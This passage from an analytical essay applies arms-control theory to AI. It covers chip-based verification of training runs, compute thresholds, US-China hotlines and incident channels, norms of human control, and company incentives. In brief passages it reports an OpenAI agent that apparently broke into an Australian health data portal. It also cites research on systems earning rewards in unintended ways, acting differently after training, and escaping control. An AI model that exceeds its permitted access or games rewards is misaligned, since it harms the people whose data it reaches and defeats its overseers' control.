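The trade-off depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use them (integration). Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals much more than the agreement requires.

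| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with limited inspection: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 |

They tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. They rate 23 cases as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biological weapons led to an agreement, and that agreement, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, has no means of verification.

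Satellites show how a technology can move into the dead zone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the Space Shuttle as one. The United States refused but couldn't find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

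The evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's theory has some weaknesses. They themselves graded both the technologies and the support for the theory, and some cases barely test it. Motor vehicles, for example, are in the dead zone and no treaty limits them, but few governments can have wanted one. The chemical industry runs through the whole economy, yet governments agreed to intrusive inspections of it, apparently because chemical weapons had so few military uses. Wide civilian use may therefore be less of an obstacle to agreement than wide military use.

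AI is not among the 24 technologies because the list covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not technologies that improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still place it in the dead zone. The same model can plan a delivery route or an air raid, and armed forces are adopting AI for tasks ranging from payroll to targeting. The example of chemical weapons suggests that narrow limits on AI could be an exception. For instance, a ban on using AI to design pathogens would affect little of what armies do with AI, although inspectors would still struggle to tell a forbidden project from medical research.

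### A cartel to keep military AI separate

In 2025 Vaynman and Volpe proposed that leading states and AI companies form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Their history of rockets gives some reason to think this could work. In 1964 American intelligence could see Soviet launch sites but could not easily tell space rockets from missiles, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads, so the United States stopped demanding inspections.

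Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better satellites. Both changes probably helped, but the difference matters for AI because better satellites can't show what a chip is computing, whereas companies could build military systems differently, for example by training separate models for the armed forces and running them in separate data centres.

The companies would have little reason to do this on their own. Suppose separation costs a company $500 million a year, and expulsion from the cartel would cost it $1 billion. If the other members have only a 30 percent chance of noticing that it has sold its ordinary model to an army, cheating saves it $500 million for an expected loss of $300 million. The cartel would therefore need monitoring of its own. It would also rely on governments to punish violations, and a government whose own army wanted the best commercial model would be tempted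 to ignore them. Models that anyone can download would make separation even harder.

Companies like rules that burden their competitors more than themselves, so a cartel might attract the largest ones. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, has objected to a related proposal on these grounds, warning that safety rules covering smaller models could give better-funded laboratories an edge (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A cartel could give its members a similar edge even if they joined for good reasons, and excluded companies would then have a motive to supply armies outside the cartel.

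Recent promises by AI companies also suggest that outsiders would need more than the companies' word. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to require audits and to place independent assessors inside companies with the same access as employees.

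### How inspectors might check an AI agreement

The most developed idea for verifying an AI agreement is to watch the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how this might catch a forbidden training run:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can gather a large number in secret.
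2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on, a short code that changes if the model does.
3. The company keeps records of how it trained its models, including the data and the intermediate versions.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that each fingerprint matches a declared training run. They can repeat part of the run to see whether the records are true.

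Random checks work because a large training run has to use many chips. If a forbidden run uses 1 percent of a country's chips, inspectors who check 300 of the country's chips, chosen at random, have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in it.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) asked whether checks like these could be as reliable as those for nuclear weapons. Baker was cautiously optimistic, provided that governments prepared early by developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and by building a partial system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will. *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, assumed that states would try hard to cheat. It still judged that many agreements could be verifiable without speculative advances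 in technology, although much of the equipment would need development and testing.

The methods are at very different stages.

| Method | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips | Makers and sellers keep records, and export controls restrict some sales | An international register, and a way to find smuggled chips or those a country makes for itself |
| Inspecting data centres | Satellites can find large sites and their power supplies | A right to enter, and a way to tell what the chips are doing |
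| Checking training records | Companies keep detailed records for their own use | Records that a rival could trust, and a tested way to repeat parts of a very large run |
| Confirming compliance without seeing the model | Some chips can run programs in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. Mathematical proofs work for small models | Chips that both sides trust, and proofs cheap enough for the largest models |

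The last method, a mathematical proof, is the most similar to the sensor at the missile plant. It lets a company show that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the calculation's contents. An inspector could learn that a training run stayed below a limit without learning anything about how the model works. If such methods become practical, they will reduce the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. But if China installed the chip, an American inspector would have to trust it, and if the chip were American, China would have to trust that it was not spying.

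Even a perfect proof covers only the chips that take part in it. Finding hidden data centres would still require access to other places, some of them military. An inspector's map of a country's computing sites would also help anyone planning the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party do the monitoring, which could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. A small version of this happened in 2026, when Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, partly because it feared showing competitors how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's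 work harder for others to check.

The arrangement protected Anthropic's secrets, but readers have to trust METR and can't see all of its reasons. An American nonprofit would have trouble reassuring the Chinese government in this way. A neutral agency might do better, although the UN's inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral and the United States still used their inspections to spy.

### What limits on computing power can still catch

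Limits on training rest on the assumption that the amount of computation used is a fair guide to what a model can do. Laws in California and New York, for instance, single out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on such thresholds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI's proposal about how companies could pace their work. According to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves"), Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that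 number in a single training run.

Anthropic's disclosure is probably reliable, since it invites stricter regulation of the company itself. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ operations") reports that the company has asked since June for a threshold ten times lower. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Other companies may therefore still need more computation. Sacks associates leading models with about 10²⁷ operations.

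In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news very bad for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, which may well have exceeded 10²⁶. That is a fair reading of the statement, but it is only temporarily reassuring if algorithms keep improving.

The threshold's importance depends on whether inspectors know where the chips are. The table is based on the assumptions that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run lasts 100 days, and inspectors check 300 chips at random from a register of one million.

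| Size of training run | Chips needed | Chance that inspectors find one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | More than 99% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 58% |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 8% |

If all chips are registered, inspectors can make up for better algorithms by checking more chips. About 1,030 checks would restore a 95 percent chance of catching the run of 10²⁵ operations. Unregistered chips are the greater danger, because better algorithms also make a secret project easier to hide.

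Publishing better algorithms makes this danger worse. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would let countries share their algorithms openly, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs a tenth as many chips as the planners expected, many more groups of chips are large enough to produce it.

However, a small secret project may not get the full benefit of published algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. To use made-up numbers, a technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A limit on computation would then also hold back some algorithmic progress. Nobody outside the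 companies seems to have the data to measure this effect.

A limit on a country's total computing power would restrict more activity than a limit on each training run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies use enormous amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. They also need it to run many copies of a finished model. A country with few chips could therefore train a capable model but would struggle to improve it quickly or use it on a large scale. ChinaTalk notes that such a limit also has an advantage for the leading country. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computation as the last, so a country that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

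OpenAI proposed limiting pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. This limit would reflect better algorithms but would miss what happens later in training. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. A limit between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan adds that a company could easily make its loss look worse, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan would combine the limit with tests of finished models and independent evaluators inside the companies.

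Inspectors would learn more about what AI can do by testing finished models than by counting chips, but testing would bring them much closer to a company's secrets. Lowering the threshold would also make monitoring more intrusive, because inspectors would have to look into many more ordinary businesses at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²⁶. Better algorithms add pressure to lower it, since they let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, and this makes it harder to find a level of monitoring that both sides can accept. Counting the total stock of chips avoids much of this problem, because an inspector can count a chip without knowing what it computes. An agreement could start with chip counts and reserve closer inspections for the largest sites, though it would miss small projects that use uncounted chips.

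## Hotlines, incident channels and norms

Rivals that can't agree to limit their weapons can still reduce the risk that a mistake starts a war. Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms. Governments accept them more easily than inspections because each side chooses what to reveal, but this also means the other side may not believe what it is told.

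### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his telegrams home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the message read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963. They chose a teleprinter because people can mishear speech or answer too quickly. Schelling was one of several people who had proposed a link, and in 1961 he chaired a US government committee on accidental war that recommended one. Gerard Smith of the State Department and the editor of Parade magazine had also pressed for it. Resistance in both capitals gave way only after the Cuban missile crisis, so Schelling deserves credit mainly for helping to develop the idea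 beforehand.

President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages over the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, Johnson used the hotline to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. In 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the invasion continued.

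### Rules for ships and routine notices

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred captains from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks, shining searchlights at their bridges or hindering their formations. It didn't limit the size of either navy or set a minimum distance between ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. By one count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s.

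The agreement worked because neither navy wanted collisions. It failed in February 1988, when two American warships asserted a right of passage through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The two sides understood each other but disagreed about the right of passage, and their governments resolved the dispute a year later by agreeing on what the law allowed.

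In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, staffed day and night. The senators who had promoted the idea wanted officials to manage crises there together, but the centres mostly passed on routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests and the movements of weapons covered by treaties. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices. In 2013 the two countries also began using the centres for cyber incidents. War on the Rocks reports that President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interfering in the American election.

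A notice is only useful if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the warning on to the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for what is believed to be the first time.

### When nobody answers

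China and the United States have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. In August 2022, China cancelled several series of military talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the American defence secretary.

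Chinese officials are reluctant to adopt safety measures of this kind because safer encounters would make it easier for American ships and aircraft to patrol near China's coast, which China opposes. American officials recall their Chinese counterparts comparing such measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The stability-instability paradox rests on similar reasoning.

Relations between the two militaries have since improved. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in November, in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it.

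### Why a standing arrangement can help

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane explained why self-interested states would build institutions that can't enforce anything. He started from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can bargain their way to an efficient result if they have good information, clear legal responsibilities and no costs of negotiating. States meet none of these conditions, so Keohane concluded that they would value an institution that provided some of them.

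Suppose two governments share ten small problems. Solving each problem would bring each government a benefit of 3, but arranging a separate negotiation would take each of them effort equal to 5, so they solve none. If setting up a standing forum takes each side effort equal to 15 and reduces the effort per negotiation to 1, each gains 2 per problem, or 20 in total, which leaves 5 after subtracting the setup effort. Maintaining the forum then takes little effort. Keohane used this point to explain why institutions often survive after the conditions that produced them have gone.

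Institutions also supply information. Suppose AI agents running on Chinese servers shut down an American hospital, and officials in Washington think there is a 30 percent chance that China did it on purpose. If it was an accident, China would report it within hours 80 percent of the time. If it was an attack, China would falsely report an accident 40 percent of the time. The table shows what the officials should then believe.

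| What happens | Chance that it was an attack |
|---|---|
| There is no channel | 30% |
| China reports an accident | 18% |
| The channel stays silent | 56% |

A working channel therefore makes silence more alarming, which could be dangerous if China is silent only because a company hasn't told its own government. The report is also useful only because an attacker would be less likely to send one. If attackers sent false reports 80 percent of the time, the officials would learn nothing from receiving one. Details the other side can check, such as server logs, make lying harder.

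Keohane's evidence came from economic cooperation among rich countries that were mostly allies. Oil importers founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, but during the 1979 shortage their governments and companies still bid against each other for supplies. In 1980, when war between Iraq and Iran caused another shortage, the agency persuaded its members to draw on their stocks, and buyers panicked less. Those stocks were also unusually high that year, so it is hard to say how much the agency contributed.

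Mearsheimer replied in the 1990s that institutions only reflect the distribution of power and do little to change how states behave. He has a point about security, where trusting the wrong rival can harm a country much more than a bad trade deal can. But his objection applies less to an incident channel, because in a real accident both sides want the other to know the truth.

### The nuclear taboo and its critics

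Norms, or shared beliefs about what is acceptable, might restrain governments even without an institution. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq against countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. She thinks a moral prohibition developed after Hiroshima and gradually changed what American leaders were willing to consider.

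Some of her best evidence comes from leaders who disliked the prohibition. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which suggests that they saw it as an obstacle. But leaders often also had practical reasons for restraint. Before the 1991 war with Iraq, Colin Powell, the top American general, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, and they found that seriously damaging a single division would take a considerable number of weapons. Other scholars instead describe a tradition of non-use. They argue that leaders follow it because breaking it would set a bad precedent, and might abandon it if the stakes were high enough.

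Survey experiments suggest that the American public is less opposed to using nuclear weapons than the word "taboo" implies. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how the United States should destroy a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

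In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described to survey respondents a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, losing 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. More than half preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and nearly half did if it would kill two million.

These results are good evidence that most Americans do not treat nuclear use as unthinkable. They are weaker evidence against Tannenwald, who was mainly writing about leaders. A respondent spends a few minutes on an imaginary war and doesn't hear from alarmed allies, generals or lawyers. Still, the results suggest that a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons might face less public resistance than her theory implies.

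A norm of human control over military AI would be harder to establish than the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Schelling thought that tradition was strong partly because the line between using no nuclear weapons and using one is so clear. Human control has no such line. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that officer is in control. Violations would also be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target.

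### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated that danger as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw an AI dialogue, like earlier climate talks, largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated it as a specialised national security matter.

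In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording covers only that decision, although some accounts describe it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. A government could still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, and the people making the final decision could then act on false information generated by AI. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026 a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China.

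The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026 amid alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed a formal dialogue. The first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and Xi then agreed to establish the dialogue formally, hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese version calls it a dialogue on AI, while the American version uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

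The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then said it covered only major military action, which would be a much narrower promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xi's published remarks say only that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise.

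It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, but as of 5 December there was no public account of the meeting or any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Putting the dialogue inside the trade talks gives it senior sponsors but also exposes it to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and China objected. Export controls derailed the Geneva talks, and China has previously cut off military contacts over disputes.

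### Which incidents to report

The US and Chinese governments haven't said publicly what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff the hotline on each side. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports hopes for a shared scale of risks. It adds that the two sides need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to do so.

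Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects notices when an AI agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

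The table compares some possible triggers.

| Incident | What a notice could prevent | Why a government might keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into the other country's systems | Retaliation for an attack nobody ordered | It would have to admit that it can't control its companies |
| A developer loses control of a model, but no harm follows | The same accident in the other country | The details could reveal secret research |
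| Someone steals a leading model | Criminals using it before anyone is ready | The other government may be the thief |
| AI causes a false alarm in a military warning system | A dangerous response to sudden military alerts | The rival would learn about a weakness |

Accidental break-ins seem to be the best incidents to report first, because the country that caused one has the most to gain from explaining it. Serious research accidents may matter more in the long run, but reporting them raises the same problem as inspections, because the details that make a report useful may also help a competitor.

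Triolo points out that neither government can report incidents it doesn't know about, so each would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious ones to it. A hotline between presidents can't help until one of them learns of the incident, which can take months. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June and the government didn't learn of it until September.

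The Cold War arrangements suggest having more than one level of communication. Technical staff could exchange frequent, routine reports, as the risk reduction centres did, while leaders kept a separate line for emergencies. These reports would also show each side what normal traffic looks like, making an odd message or a sudden silence easier to interpret.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

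For 13 years, governments have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. The conference didn't decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

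The talks run by consensus, so any participating government can block the result. Supporters of stricter rules could move to a separate forum, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A weaker text that all three accepted might affect more weapons than a stricter treaty without them. If Tannenwald is right, the text might also restrain states without being legally binding, because the nuclear taboo developed without a treaty that bound the nuclear powers not to use their weapons. But a taboo works only if states can recognise a violation, so the experts' definition of human control may matter more than the text's legal status.

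### Whether channels lead to limits

Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks that the US-China arrangement is a confidence-building measure and not arms control, because it wouldn't restrain AI development or change the balance of power. Measures like this are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a 2011 agreement among European and North American countries. Negotiating can also become an end in itself, with diplomats meeting repeatedly without making anyone safer. But Lonergan thinks even a failed measure can have one benefit, because a rival's sudden break from an agreed routine may be an early warning of trouble.

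In the Cold War, communication channels and arms limits tended to arrive together. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests came two months after the hotline, the ABM Treaty a day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the treaty on medium-range missiles three months after the agreement on risk reduction centres. Better relations could have produced both, so the timing doesn't show that the channels led to the limits. The centres did make the missile treaty easier to run, since the two sides used them to send the notifications it required.

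Europe offers better evidence that agreements to share military information can lead to limits on weapons. In 1975, 35 countries agreed in Helsinki to give notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and agreed that none could refuse inspectors from the others. Four years later, most of these countries signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. The change in Soviet policy under Gorbachev was probably more important, but governments' years of practice in counting one another's forces made the treaty easier to design and check.

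The United States and China have had military hotlines and talks for decades without agreeing to limit any weapon, so channels don't lead to limits by themselves. For now, the AI channel looks more like a substitute for limits than a step toward them. Bessent said the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

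The channel could still help prepare for limits if it led both governments to define serious incidents, require companies to report them and employ technical staff who know their counterparts, all of which a treaty would also need. A phone line that leaders use only in emergencies would produce almost none of this, although it might stop an accident from turning into a war.

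## Where the theory's assumptions do not fit AI

Brodie, Schelling and Jervis made three assumptions that don't fit AI well. They assumed that rivals were competing over weapons and, for the most part, that weapons did what their owners ordered. They also wrote about governments that owned their weapons, so they rarely had to consider governments that depend on a company for information. A government can't report an AI accident over a hotline until the company responsible has told it.

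### Companies that own the technology

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the race to AGI is in practice between mostly American companies.

Unlike the United States and China, American companies have an authority above them, since Congress could order them all to slow down and punish any that didn't. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft backed the idea. Each company may still fear being the only one to hold back, but a law could remove that fear. Anarchy therefore can't fully explain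 why these companies keep racing. Opponents of such a law can still appeal to anarchy between states by arguing that Chinese companies wouldn't have to obey it.

A company also has different payoffs from its country. Suppose rushing to train a new model carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. Success is worth 20 to the company and 30 to the country as a whole. The country would lose 500 in a disaster, but the company can lose only the 50 it owns. On average, the company gains 13 from rushing and the country loses 23. A government might therefore be in a stag hunt with its rival while its companies behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

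Companies also influence what governments believe about their rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to seek contracts and avoid regulation. It draws on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022 while warning Congress about Chinese spending. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later co-wrote the MAIM proposal.

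This is good evidence that companies had a motive to exaggerate the threat, but weaker evidence that they changed policy. One official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. The companies also disagree about chip exports. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls and Nvidia for looser ones, and each presents its position as the way to beat China. A theory that replaced the national interest with the interest of "the industry" would have trouble explaining this disagreement.

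The games of mutual restraint still apply if the players are companies, and the Armstrong model of an AI race already describes teams rather than states. Deterrence theory needs more revision. China might threaten an American data centre, but a company decides what to train there, so the threat works only if the company's managers fear it or the government is willing to overrule them. A treaty between governments has the same weakness, which is one reason some scholars want companies to join an AI cartel themselves.

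### A technology with many uses

Scharre objected to calling AI competition an arms race on the grounds that AI is not a weapon. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a general-purpose technology such as AI adds most to a country's power when it spreads through the whole economy, which may matter more than inventing it first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use in many industries.

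Suppose a new generation of AI raises the output of any business that uses it by 10 percent. If businesses producing a fifth of a country's output adopt it, the economy grows by 2 percent. A rival that gets the same technology seven months later but spreads it to half its economy grows by 5 percent. Comparing the two countries' best models would give the wrong idea of which was becoming stronger.

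China's published plans fit this view. According to Transformer, its main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the state planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state bid for AGI would probably require. But Abiri quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 order to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. China also has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. A government short of chips would sensibly emphasise applications whatever its ambitions, so the present strategy is weak evidence of what China would do with more chips.

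American officials have disagreed about what it means to win the AI race. Many in the Biden administration thought the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. David Sacks, as President Trump's adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Two countries can both do well in a competition for customers, even if each wants the larger share, but only one can gain a decisive strategic advantage.

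If Ding is right, Waltz's worry about relative gains still applies, but power would shift over years rather than weeks, which would make preventive attack less tempting in Powell's model. Destroying a laboratory would also achieve less, since it wouldn't remove what thousands of businesses had already learned. Limits on AI as a whole would cost more than limits on missiles, because both sides would give up economic growth.

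Ding's evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. AI that could do the work of engineers might spread without a large trained workforce, and AI that sped up AI research might give the leader a great advantage before the rest of the economy had time to adapt. AI can also be used as a weapon, and a system that breaks into military networks doesn't need to spread through the economy to alarm a rival. Ding's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that being first is decisive, but it can't rule out that possibility.

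### Weapons that may not obey

Rendall and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that a race to superintelligence would combine two old dangers, being overtaken and starting a war, with the new danger of losing control of the technology. Capable systems trained by reinforcement learning often earn rewards in ways nobody intended. Even when a system behaves well in training, its developers may not know why, so it could behave differently later. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

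The risk of losing control of AI gives each state a reason to want its rival to keep control too. The United States is usually safer if a Chinese missile fails, but Americans would also be in danger if China lost control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore think that even a state acting alone has reason to publish what it learns about controlling AI. They point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

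Hatz describes a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that complex safety technologies are hard to transfer without trust, because the two sides have to work closely together and each risks revealing secrets. A published AI training method would be easy to share, but help with a particular model would not. In the Stafford model, making a dangerous technology a little safer can also encourage states to use it more.

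Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

### What the OpenAI incidents show

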